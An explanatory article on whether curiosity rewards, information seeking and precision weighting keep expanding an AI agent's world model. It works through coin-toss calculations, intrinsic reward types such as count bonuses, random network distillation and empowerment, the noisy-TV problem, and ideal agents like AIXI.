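# Curiosity, information seeking and precision weighting: do they keep widening an agent's world model?

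## World models, relevance and three ways a model can grow

Curiosity, in people and other animals, is a drive to find things out even when doing so brings no immediate benefit. Researchers have given some artificial agents (programs or robots that observe an environment and choose actions in it) a counterpart, an intrinsic reward that the agent computes for itself, for example for reaching somewhere new or learning something. Active inference, a theory of brains and agents, holds that every agent acts partly to reduce its uncertainty and weights each signal by its precision, or expected reliability. Both ideas suggest that an agent will keep learning. It is less clear whether the agent will also model more and more of the world, and the answer depends heavily on what "more" means.

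### What a world model is

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what will happen, including what its own actions will cause. People rely on one constantly without noticing. In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a man making a midnight snack. To plan a turkey sandwich and a beer, the man has to expect that the sandwich will travel with the plate when he carries it to his chair, and that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle. He notices these expectations only when something violates them, such as when the mayonnaise has set hard or someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf.

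Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tentatively trace the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions, which would let it try out alternatives before choosing one.

Machine-learning researchers build such models as neural networks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) of Google DeepMind describe Dreamer 4, an agent they made for the video game Minecraft. They first trained a network on recorded video of the game and the players' mouse and keyboard actions to predict what would happen next, given the scene so far and the action taken. They then added outputs that predict rewards and propose actions, and let the agent practise on sequences the network generated, with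 no contact with the game. The agent learned to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions and which no earlier agent had managed from recorded data alone. Because the researchers kept the network frozen during practice, the agent got better at Minecraft while its model of the game did not grow, so skill by itself is a poor sign of a growing model.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that learned to collect the same diamonds from scratch, without human data. When an agent gathers its own experience like this, its actions determine what its model can learn about, and a curiosity reward is one way to steer those actions.

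Researchers disagree on how much the term "world model" should cover. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robots that handle objects, some reserve it for systems that generate video and others for systems that predict a compressed internal description. Both uses involve predicting how an environment changes and how actions affect it.

### The bomb on the wagon

A model can contain the right facts and still not help when the agent has to act. Dennett illustrated this with a robot called R1, whose spare battery was on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 retrieved the battery by pulling the wagon out of the room before the bomb went off, but the bomb was on the wagon too. R1 had stored that fact but did not infer that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb.

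The designers in the story try again with R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plan one at a time. It has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls and is starting a proof about the wheels when the bomb explodes. They then build R2D1, which sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still adding to its list of implications to ignore when the bomb explodes again.

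The relevance problem is how an agent picks out what matters to a decision without checking everything it knows. Philosophers often call it the frame problem, a name that originally had a narrower meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the name to work on logic by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969. Suppose a red object in a house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, and two formulas describe how painting changes an object's colour and how moving changes its position. Classical logic lets us conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the formulas don't rule out that moving changes colour. One can add an axiom for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, which is close to 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. Logicians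 have since found workable ways to state that things stay as they were unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the entry treats the technical problem as more or less solved.

The wider problem remains because relevance depends on what the agent is doing. After taking a cup from a cupboard, a tea-making robot needs to register that it can now fill the cup, while a cleaning robot needs to register the bare patch of shelf. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant, so no limit drawn in advance will be safe. One common answer is that people also stop thinking too early and make mistakes. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how they decide where to stop, and he seems right, since R1 also stopped early.

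Dennett also argued that better knowledge would not have saved the robots. R1D1 could have perfect probabilities for every detectable effect of its plan: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It needs the last of these, but it couldn't tell that from the number. The argument matters for any agent with a drive to reduce uncertainty, because such a drive can at best give the agent accurate probabilities.

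It is less clear how far this applies to a learned network. Dennett's robots store sentences and work through them, whereas Dreamer 4 predicts a whole scene at once. If its training videos included enough loaded wagons, such a network might predict the bomb rolling out of the door without a separate inference. It would still have to select which plans to simulate and which feature of the predicted scene to act on. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) makes a related distinction between information, which it defines as a statistical correlation between two systems, and relevance, which depends on the agent's needs and concerns. Some active-inference theorists hold that precision selects what is relevant, a claim that needs separate examination.

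### Cups, rooms and moods

The question is whether a drive to reduce uncertainty keeps enlarging what an agent models. A household robot, for example, might have a model consisting of a map of the rooms, a list of objects and a belief about where each object is. On its first day it does not know which of three kitchen cupboards holds the cups, so it opens them to find out. This is sharpening, which means becoming more certain about things the model already represents.

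A week later someone leaves the study door open. The robot goes in and learns where the chair stands and that the rug catches its wheels. This increases its coverage, the share of the reachable environment in which its model predicts well.

After some months, the robot begins to represent that the residents have moods. Until then, a cup missing from the kitchen in the evening was an occasional irregularity. Now the model contains a variable, the resident's mood, on which the irregularity depends. This is model expansion, the addition of new variables or hypotheses to a model. Moods are a useful test because builders of world models tend to leave such things out. *AI and World Models* (2026) observes that descriptions of these systems focus on physical laws and consequences, though an AI system's actions can also have undesirable effects in the human and social world.

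Whether growth counts as coverage or expansion depends partly on how the designers built the model. If the map already had a blank space for the study, the robot only has to fill it in. If the list of rooms was fixed at four, the robot must add a fifth before it can learn anything there, so a single visit involves both expansion and coverage.

### Uncertainty, measured with a coin

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed: H = −Σ p log₂ p. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit (0.69 nats), a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has zero.

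Information gain measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which it is. Tails on the first toss shows that the coin is fair and gains the whole bit. Heads raises the probability that it is two-headed from 1/2 to 2/3. The gain is the sum, over both hypotheses, of the new probability times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of new to old, or about 0.08 bits. The probability of heads is 3/4, so the expected information gain before the toss is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1, or roughly 0.31 bits.

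The same coin illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. The first toss has a 3/4 chance of heads and therefore an entropy of 0.81 bits. Someone who already knew which coin it was would still face 1 bit if it was fair and none if it was two-headed, an average of 0.5 bits. Researchers call this average aleatoric uncertainty, after the Latin *alea*, for dice, because it comes from chance. The remaining 0.31 bits come from not knowing which coin it is, and are called epistemic uncertainty. More tosses will gradually remove the epistemic part but leave the aleatoric part unchanged. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that however long a person watches a fair coin, the next toss still has a 50% chance of heads. It adds that estimates of a coin's bias improve only with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving the error takes four times the data.

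If the coin proves to be fair, the observer has learned something, yet the entropy of the next toss rises from 0.81 bits to 1. Frequent surprise therefore does not prove ignorance. Designers of curious agents differ in which of the two uncertainties they reward.

The line between chance and missing knowledge also depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two classes of data points that overlap when a learner has one measurement of each point, which makes some cases look like pure chance. With a second measurement, the classes no longer overlap and those cases stop looking random. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows its full physical state. Similarly, if one of the household robot's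 cups goes missing one evening in ten, a robot without a variable for moods can assign that event a probability of exactly 10% and be perfectly calibrated, but it still faces 0.47 bits of uncertainty every evening. A robot that represents moods, and can read them from how the front door closes, might predict which evening it will be.

### Why evidence for one is not evidence for another

An agent can become ever more certain about the regions it samples while learning nothing about the others. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example that has two regions. In the first, every observation is a fair coin flip. In the second, every observation equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who samples only the first region has 1 bit of uncertainty about the second after ten observations and still has 1 bit after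 ten million, while a single observation of the second region removes all of it. Occasional observations of the second region help only in proportion to their frequency. If one observation in ten thousand falls there, an observer who has made a thousand observations has less than a one in ten chance of having seen the second region at all.

The construction is deliberately extreme. The first region gives no information about the second, whereas a robot in a real house would learn a fair amount about floors and doors in general from the kitchen. So the proof shows that sharpening can happen without coverage, but not how often it does in practice. Young also criticized a common measure of what remains to be learned, the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Under one kind of training, the disagreement falls to zero although real uncertainty remains. In Young's experiments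 it shrank by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed flat. An agent that relied on this measure could stop exploring too soon.

Unlike Young's observer, a curious agent chooses where to look. If its model contains the hidden bit as an unknown, the expected information gain is zero in the first region and one bit in the second, so it goes to the second. Curiosity rewards are used in the hope that uncertainty about unvisited places will draw the agent to them.

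Model expansion is a problem for that hope. An agent computes information gain over the hypotheses in its model, so a missing hypothesis contributes nothing. Bayes' rule cannot add it, because the rule multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by how well it predicted the new observation and then rescales, which leaves a probability of zero at zero. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Approximation uncertainty concerns how close a learner has come to the best hypothesis among those it considers, and more data reduces it. Model uncertainty concerns whether the learner is considering the right hypotheses. A robot whose model leaves out the residents' moods could visit every room, learn every cupboard and still expect to gain nothing from watching their faces. Some further step has to put moods into the model, and it is an open question whether a drive to reduce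 uncertainty can supply it.

A model can also gain variables without predicting better. When the robot first represents moods, it doesn't know anyone's mood, so it has more unknowns than before and its predictions may be no better. A researcher who counted new variables would still record this as progress.

Experiments seldom measure all of this at once. Studies of curious agents often report state coverage, usually the number of different situations the agent reached, but an agent can pass through a room without learning what happens in it. Keller and colleagues say that state coverage and quick adaptation to new tasks are useful proxies, but that neither alone specifies what an agent should learn about its world. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) argue in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* that clear reconstructed images and success at a task do not show that a model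 would correctly predict the result of an action the agent did not take. They propose testing this directly by changing an action slightly and checking how the model's prediction changes.

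## What curiosity rewards pay for and when they stop paying

Whether a curious agent sharpens its model, extends its coverage or does neither depends largely on which quantity its designers reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less. Usually the reward comes from a task, such as one point each time a robot opens a drawer. If points are rare, an agent that starts by moving at random may never earn one, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, so that at step t the agent receives

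r_t = e_t + β·i_t

where e_t is the reward from the task, i_t is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the second counts. Some experimenters drop e_t and let the agent run on i_t alone.

Because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over future steps, it will cross familiar ground to reach something new if the new thing is close enough. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay, sets how close it must be. At γ = 0.99, a bonus 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and at 0.999 for 90%. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) also argued, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, that the sum should continue past the end of a game. Suppose a player suspects that there is a secret room behind a risky jump. A player who fails the jump loses only the time it takes to play back to the same spot. If the sum stopped at "game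 over", a failed jump would instead count as losing every later discovery, and an agent trained that way would avoid jumping.

An intrinsic reward also changes as the agent learns. The agent earns a point every day for opening the drawer, but a new room stops being new after a while. Different kinds of intrinsic reward decline for different reasons.

### Visit counts

The simplest curiosity reward is based on visit counts. An agent that has been in state s (a full description of its situation) N(s) times receives a bonus of 1/√N(s), or in some versions 1/N(s). Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues explain the square root in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). An agent's uncertainty about the rewards and results of an action shrinks as 1/√N, so a bonus of that size makes up for how much the agent might be underrating the action. They cite a proof by Kolter and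 Ng (2009) that a bonus that shrinks faster than 1/N can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent may settle for a poor option before it has properly tried a better one.

A count bonus never reaches zero, but it becomes negligible once the agent has been everywhere many times. It pushes the agent to spread its visits, which is only part of coverage. The formula that Bellemare and colleagues start from helps by counting pairs of state and action, so the agent has to try each action in each place.

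*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses a variant that does not fade. The reward is −ln(N(s)/T), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and T is the total number of visits to all states. An agent that divides its time evenly among 100 states earns ln 100, or about 4.6, at each of them, whether it has taken a thousand steps or a million. Keller and colleagues classify rewards for visiting rarely sampled states separately from curiosity, because these rewards encourage an agent to keep moving around even when it can already predict what will happen.

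Counting stops working when the agent sees the world through a camera, because almost no image occurs twice and almost every count stays at one. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, calculated from a density model that gives each image a probability based on how well it matches what the agent has seen. For example, the model might give an image a probability of 0.02, then 0.03 after training on it once. If these probabilities were the simple proportions N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), N would be about 1.9 and n about 97. The agent therefore treats the image as one it has seen about twice, even if it has never seen that exact image.

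They tested this on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time it happened and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. This order was correct because by the end the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) adds that pseudo-counts are hard to compute because they need a powerful density model that learns from each observation as it arrives.

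### Prediction error

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent could be curious about whatever its own model predicts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward as

i_t = −ln p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

Here x_t is the agent's observation, a_t is its action, and φ converts an observation into a shorter list of numbers, called features. The reward is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. It is 0 for an outcome the model was certain of, 0.69 nats for one it gave probability 0.5, and 4.6 nats for one it gave probability 0.01. Programmers often use the squared distance between the predicted and actual features instead, which amounts to assuming that errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

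The paper on random network distillation lists four causes of a large prediction error: the model has seen too little similar data, the outcome is partly random, the model lacks necessary information or capacity, or training failed to find the best version of the model. Only the first makes the error a good guide to where to explore. The reward therefore falls to zero only if the world is predictable, the model can predict it and the training works. When too little data is the main cause, the reward leads the agent to cover more of the world, because models err most in unfamiliar places, and what it learns there also improves the model. When another cause dominates, the agent can keep returning to a place where it learns nothing.

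Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of tree leaves in a breeze. A model that predicts every pixel will always get the leaves wrong, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep watching them. They instead predict only features that matter to the agent. They divide the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle someone else is driving, and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. They argue that good features should include only the first two.

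To find such features, they train an inverse model, a network that infers from two successive observations which action the agent took between them. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help with this task and training doesn't push the network to represent them. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its squared error is the reward.

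### Random network distillation

Random network distillation replaces the prediction problem with one that contains no chance at all. The agent passes each observation x through a network f, whose weights are set at random and never change. It trains a second network, f̂, to reproduce the output, and the reward is the remaining error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The correct answer depends only on x, and f̂ can have the same design as f, which rules out randomness and a limited model as causes of error. The remaining error comes mainly from unfamiliarity with x. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits by training f̂ on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measuring its error on new examples of the other digit. The error was smaller when the training set contained more examples of that digit.

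In the digit test, ordinary training did not teach f̂ to copy f perfectly on every possible input. f̂ might still do so in other cases, since the two can be identical in design, and the bonus would then vanish even for things the agent had never seen. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out that the random starting weights make the bonus uneven between states before the agent has learned anything. It also describes inconsistent bonuses after many updates to f̂, which hinder deep exploration.

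The reward works much like a visit count that also covers similar observations. It falls to zero once the agent has seen enough of a kind of image, so it pushes the agent to see a wider range. It doesn't directly sharpen the agent's predictions, because learning to reproduce a random network's outputs doesn't teach the agent what will happen next. For that, the agent needs a separate model that learns from the experience it gathers.

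### Information gain and disagreement

A reward can also measure how much the agent has learned. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) reward the change in the agent's beliefs about θ, the unknown parameters that govern how the world responds to actions:

i_t = KL[ p(θ | history, a_t, s_{t+1}) ‖ p(θ | history) ]

The information gain for the possibly two-headed coin was a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The expected information gain is the average KL divergence over the possible next states, and it is the epistemic part of the agent's uncertainty about the next state.

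An exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so VIME's model stores a mean and a spread for every weight, and the reward measures how far these shift after an observation. The reward falls to zero when observations stop changing the agent's beliefs, so by definition the agent earns reward for sharpening them. It also earns reward for coverage as long as θ includes parameters for places it has not visited.

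Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for density models of the kind they use, the information gain from an observation is at most 1 divided by its pseudo-count. Combined with Kolter and Ng's result, this means that an agent rewarded only for immediate information gain may explore too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The reward can fade too early even if it tracks learning accurately. However, the guarantee concerns how well an agent eventually collects task rewards, so it doesn't apply to an agent without a task.

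Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use a substitute for information gain that is easier to compute. They train five networks to predict the next state, starting each from different weights and giving each its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of the five predictions, which is low where the agent has plenty of data and high where it has little.

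A reward for disagreement between networks doesn't depend on the actual next state, so the agent can compute it before acting, but it can compute a prediction error only afterwards. The disagreement reward encourages both coverage and sharpening, and it falls to zero when the networks agree. Young's experiments showed, however, that agreement doesn't always mean the agent has learned.

### Learning progress

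Schmidhuber published a second idea in 1991: reward the agent for improvement in its predictions. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner later developed it, in 2007, for agents that are meant to go through a kind of mental development. If e_n(A) is the model's error on some event A after n observations, learning progress is

e_n(A) − e_{n+1}(A)

The reward is zero when the agent has mastered something, because the error can't fall any further. It is also zero when the agent makes no progress, either because the thing is random or because it is too hard for the model. The method is attractive because it directs the agent to what it can learn at the moment.

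Rewarding improvement encourages an agent to sharpen its existing predictions. It does less to widen coverage, because an agent has to try something at least twice before it can measure any improvement, and nothing in the formula sends it somewhere for the first time. The reward is also zero both for noise and for a real regularity that the model cannot yet represent. If the robot had been rewarded this way, it would have stopped investigating the missing cups as soon as it learned how often they went missing.

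Measuring progress also takes a lot of computation. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that no computationally feasible way to do it was known. Chance makes it harder, because even a perfect model's errors vary from one observation to the next. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the best prediction has a squared error of 0.04 after heads and 0.64 after tails. An agent that compared only two successive tosses could mistake this difference for progress or a setback, so it has to average over many tosses.

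Some of the other signals are closely related. Prediction gain is the rise in an image's log probability after one more viewing, which is ln(0.03/0.02), or about 0.41 nats, in the pseudo-count example. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that earlier researchers had used similar quantities to measure learning progress. One of Schmidhuber's later proposals was to use improvement in how compactly an agent can describe its past. Houthooft and colleagues showed that, if the agent's approximation of its beliefs is perfect, this improvement amounts to information gain with the old and new beliefs swapped in the formula.

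### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards control. It measures how much the agent's choice of action A tells an observer about the state S′ that follows:

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

I is the mutual information, in nats or bits, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. Four actions that reliably lead to four different places give an empowerment of ln 4, about 1.39 nats. If all four lead to the same place, or to a random place regardless of which action the agent takes, empowerment is zero.

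Empowerment measures how much difference the agent's actions make, and it does not fall as the agent learns. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world, an agent could step forward, turn left or turn right. On ordinary floor these actions lead to three different states, so empowerment is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, on every such tile, and the agent gains nothing by going elsewhere. An unexplored tile may look worse, because a model that has not yet learned what the actions do there predicts the same result for each of them. Their simplest agent, when rewarded only for empowerment, stayed where it started.

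Empowerment alone doesn't push an agent to sharpen its world model or widen what the model covers. It can help indirectly, though. Mantiuk and colleagues mention a child who learns to walk and can then reach places they couldn't before.

### A coin tossed a hundred times

These signals behave very differently when an agent learns a coin's bias, the probability q that it lands heads. The agent starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The coin is fair, and in this run heads and tails come up equally often.

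| Signal | First toss | After 10 tosses | After 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, 1/√N | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Prediction error, average −ln p (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.19 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Disagreement (variance) | depends on starting weights | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Learning progress (nats per toss) | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| Empowerment from tossing (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

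The units differ, and designers scale each signal with their own β, so only the way each row changes is meaningful.

The agent's uncertainty about the first toss is 0.69 nats. If it knew the coin's bias, q, its uncertainty would average 0.50 nats over all possible values of q, because many of the possible coins are heavily biased and therefore fairly predictable. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the expected information gain. After n tosses, the variance of the agent's estimate of q is about q(1 − q)/n. Dividing this variance by 2q(1 − q) gives the approximate expected gain from the next toss, which is 1/(2n) nats for any coin. Disagreement falls at the same rate because it estimates the same variance.

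Averaged over all possible coins, the agent's surprise is higher than it would be if the agent knew q, and the difference equals the expected information gain. Learning progress is the rate at which this difference shrinks, about 1/(2n²) per toss, so it fades faster than the other rewards.

Prediction error is as high at the end as at the beginning, even though the agent knew nothing about the coin at first and now knows its bias quite accurately. The error stays high only because the tosses are random. With a two-headed coin, prediction error would have worked well as a reward, falling from 0.69 at the first toss to 0.09 after ten tosses and 0.01 after a hundred.

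Empowerment is zero because tossing gives the agent no control over the result. If the agent could also put the coin down with either face up, empowerment would be 0.69 nats, and would still be 0.69 after a million tosses.

The rewards in the fading rows may not fade in practice, because some methods rescale them. VIME divides each information gain by the typical size of recent gains to emphasise relative differences. If the agent could only toss the coin, its gain after a hundred tosses would be just 0.005 nats, but that is about 95% of the median of the previous ten gains, so the agent would receive nearly the same reward as before. Random network distillation rescales its bonus in a similar way. So whether a reward stops in a working agent often depends on whether anything more informative is within reach.

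### The noisy television

The room could also have a television that jumps to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. With ten equally likely channels, an agent with a perfect model of the television still has an average prediction error of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per press. With a thousand channels, the error is 6.9 nats. Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study that the expected reward for a perfectly modelled random event is its entropy, so the agent will seek the events with the most entropy. It would leave the coin for the television and stay there. This is called the noisy-TV problem. When Burda and colleagues put such a television into a maze, it greatly slowed the agents' learning.

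Real environments contain many such sources, including moving shadows, slipping motors and other agents whose movements are hard to predict. These sources don't have to be random. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot arm that plays with a bunch of keys. The keys obey the laws of physics, but their final positions are so hard to predict that the robot could keep playing with them and never try another object.

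Information gain, disagreement and learning progress all avoid the trap in principle. Once a model has learned that each channel comes up one time in ten, it gains no information from further presses. If each network in an ensemble predicts a single picture, they will all settle on the average of the ten channels. The prediction error stays high because that average never appears on the screen, but the disagreement disappears because the networks make the same prediction. This can still take a while, since a random event needs many observations before its probabilities are settled. Mantiuk and colleagues' information-seeking agent kept returning to slippery ice, where it often slid into lava.

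A count-based bonus shrinks when a television has only ten channels, falling to 0.10 after a hundred viewings of each. It stays high when the television shows static, because even a screen of 8 × 8 black or white dots has 2⁶⁴ possible pictures, about 18 billion billion, so practically every frame is new.

Random network distillation was designed to remove randomness from the prediction problem, but *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train without task rewards, lists it as vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem and lists disagreement as immune. Both descriptions of random network distillation can be right. The correct output for any given picture is fixed, so the bonus for the ten channels fades as the predictor learns them. Fresh static, however, keeps supplying pictures that the predictor has never seen, and the bonus will fall only if the predictor learns to treat all static alike.

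Features from an inverse model filter out moving leaves and a television that changes channel by itself, but they do not help when the agent holds the remote control. The inverse model is trained to detect the agent's actions, and a change of channel then shows that the agent pressed the button. The features will therefore represent the channel, and the agent must again predict a random picture. Empowerment has the opposite weakness. It gives very little reward for a remote control that picks channels at random, but it permanently gives 2.3 nats for one that reliably selects any of ten channels.

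A reward called information gain can continue after an agent's world model has stopped improving. Mantiuk and colleagues used a version of Dreamer, for which calculating the expected change in the model would have taken too much computation. They instead rewarded the difference between what the model predicted about its current hidden state and what it concluded after seeing the next image, which they also called information gain. With a fair coin, a perfect model would predict heads and tails equally and then see the result, so it would receive a reward of 0.69 nats on every toss. The agent learns how each toss landed but nothing more about how coins behave.

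### What the representation leaves out

The agent calculates each of these rewards from its own representations. If two situations x and x′ have the same features, φ(x) = φ(x′), they share one count, the same predictions and the same errors. Information gain is limited in the same way. Features cannot carry more information about θ than the observation they came from, and if they omit a detail, they carry no information about anything that only that detail reveals.

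Suppose an agent's features record that a coin is on the table but not which face is up. Each toss adds to the same count whichever way the coin lands. Prediction error soon falls to zero because the coin is on the table every time. The agent can gain no information about the coin's bias, and there is no model disagreement or learning progress to reward. Even being able to turn the coin over gives the agent no empowerment, because its features are the same for both faces.

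Random network distillation works on the image instead of learned features, but the image has usually lost some information before the agent sees it. Pathak and colleagues (2017) converted their game screens to greyscale and shrank them to 42 × 42 pixels. A red key and a green key of equal brightness would have looked the same, so no curiosity reward could have led the agent to test whether they open different doors.

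Designers have good reason to discard information, since doing so removes noise such as the leaves. Burda and colleagues say that features for curiosity should be compact, so that they are easy to predict; sufficient, so that they keep what is important; and stable, so that the reward doesn't shift for no reason. None of the four kinds of features they compared clearly met all three criteria. Raw pixels keep all the information but are hard to predict. Features from a random network never change but may lose something important. Features from a network trained to compress and rebuild images keep nearly everything, which can include the noise, and they change during training.

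The features from an inverse model are compact, but it is doubtful whether they are sufficient. Pathak and colleagues wanted them to include things that the agent does not control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver. But the network learns only to identify the agent's own actions, and the vehicle's approach usually doesn't help with that. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible drawback. It would be a serious one for the household robot, because a resident's mood rarely helps identify whether the robot has just turned left or right, so training would not push the network to represent the mood any more than the leaves.

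A variable discarded from the model can still cause prediction errors. The robot without moods in its model finds a cup missing one evening in ten, and its prediction error averages 0.33 nats per evening (the 0.47 bits calculated earlier). Rewards for information gain and learning progress fade there, so the robot would lose interest. A reward for prediction error persists, and in this case it would keep the robot near something worth discovering. But the robot would get the same reward from a television that shows one rare channel one time in ten, and it is rewarded for looking at the place where the cup should be, with nothing extra for looking at the residents' faces.

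In many agents the representation changes with experience, so a curiosity reward can still add distinctions to it indirectly. Keller and colleagues computed the reward from the world model's own features but blocked it from altering those features directly, so it affects the model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect. Some of their models have to reconstruct each image from their features. If a reward for poor predictions kept a robot with such a model near the front door in the evenings, the robot would collect many images of faces, and in learning to reconstruct them the model might begin to encode the difference between a cheerful face and a gloomy one. The training on images would have added that difference, and the reward would only have kept the robot at the door. Until the model's features for the two faces differ, every reward described here has the same value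 for both.

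## Proofs about ideal knowledge-seeking agents

No curiosity reward can lead an agent to learn a distinction that its features leave out. Some theorists have studied agents without this limitation, whose models contain every world that a computer program could simulate. Nobody can build such an agent, because no computer can do the exact calculations. Proofs about these agents are still useful, because if one stops learning, a missing hypothesis can't be the cause.

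### AIXI

Most of this work starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In the framework of his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent and its environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program could compute. Before it acts, it gives each environment ν the weight

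w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and always chooses the action with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

AIXI never needs model expansion. Its list of programs already includes any that could simulate the residents of a house and their moods, and learning only shifts weight towards such a program. AIXI can still fail to learn what the world is like, because it explores only when it expects to gain more reward from exploring than it gives up. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, explain that an agent with this kind of prior eventually predicts the rewards of its own way of acting, but generally does not learn the results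 of actions it doesn't take.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show how this can end exploration in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent is a simplified AIXI with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i from 0 upwards. Its discount factor is 0.9.

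At step 0 there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already gives a reward. On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, trying it once is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.5875. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, it can rule out every i up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If the true i is 1,000, the agent will never learn that action 1 gives a reward, and from then on it will get half the reward it could have had.

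The agent makes no mistake in this example. It knows that it might be wrong about action 1, and it calculates that it would lose too much by checking.

### Seeking entropy and seeking information

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that learns the way AIXI does, but whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Because it has no rewards to collect, it can spend all its time exploring, while an ordinary learner has to divide its time between the two.

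Researchers have defined "knowledge" for such an agent in two ways. An entropy-seeking agent chooses the actions whose results it finds hardest to predict. It maximises the expected value of −log₂ ξ for what it is about to see, where ξ is the average of all the environments it considers possible, weighted by their current probabilities. An information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs about which environment it is in. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced this second version.

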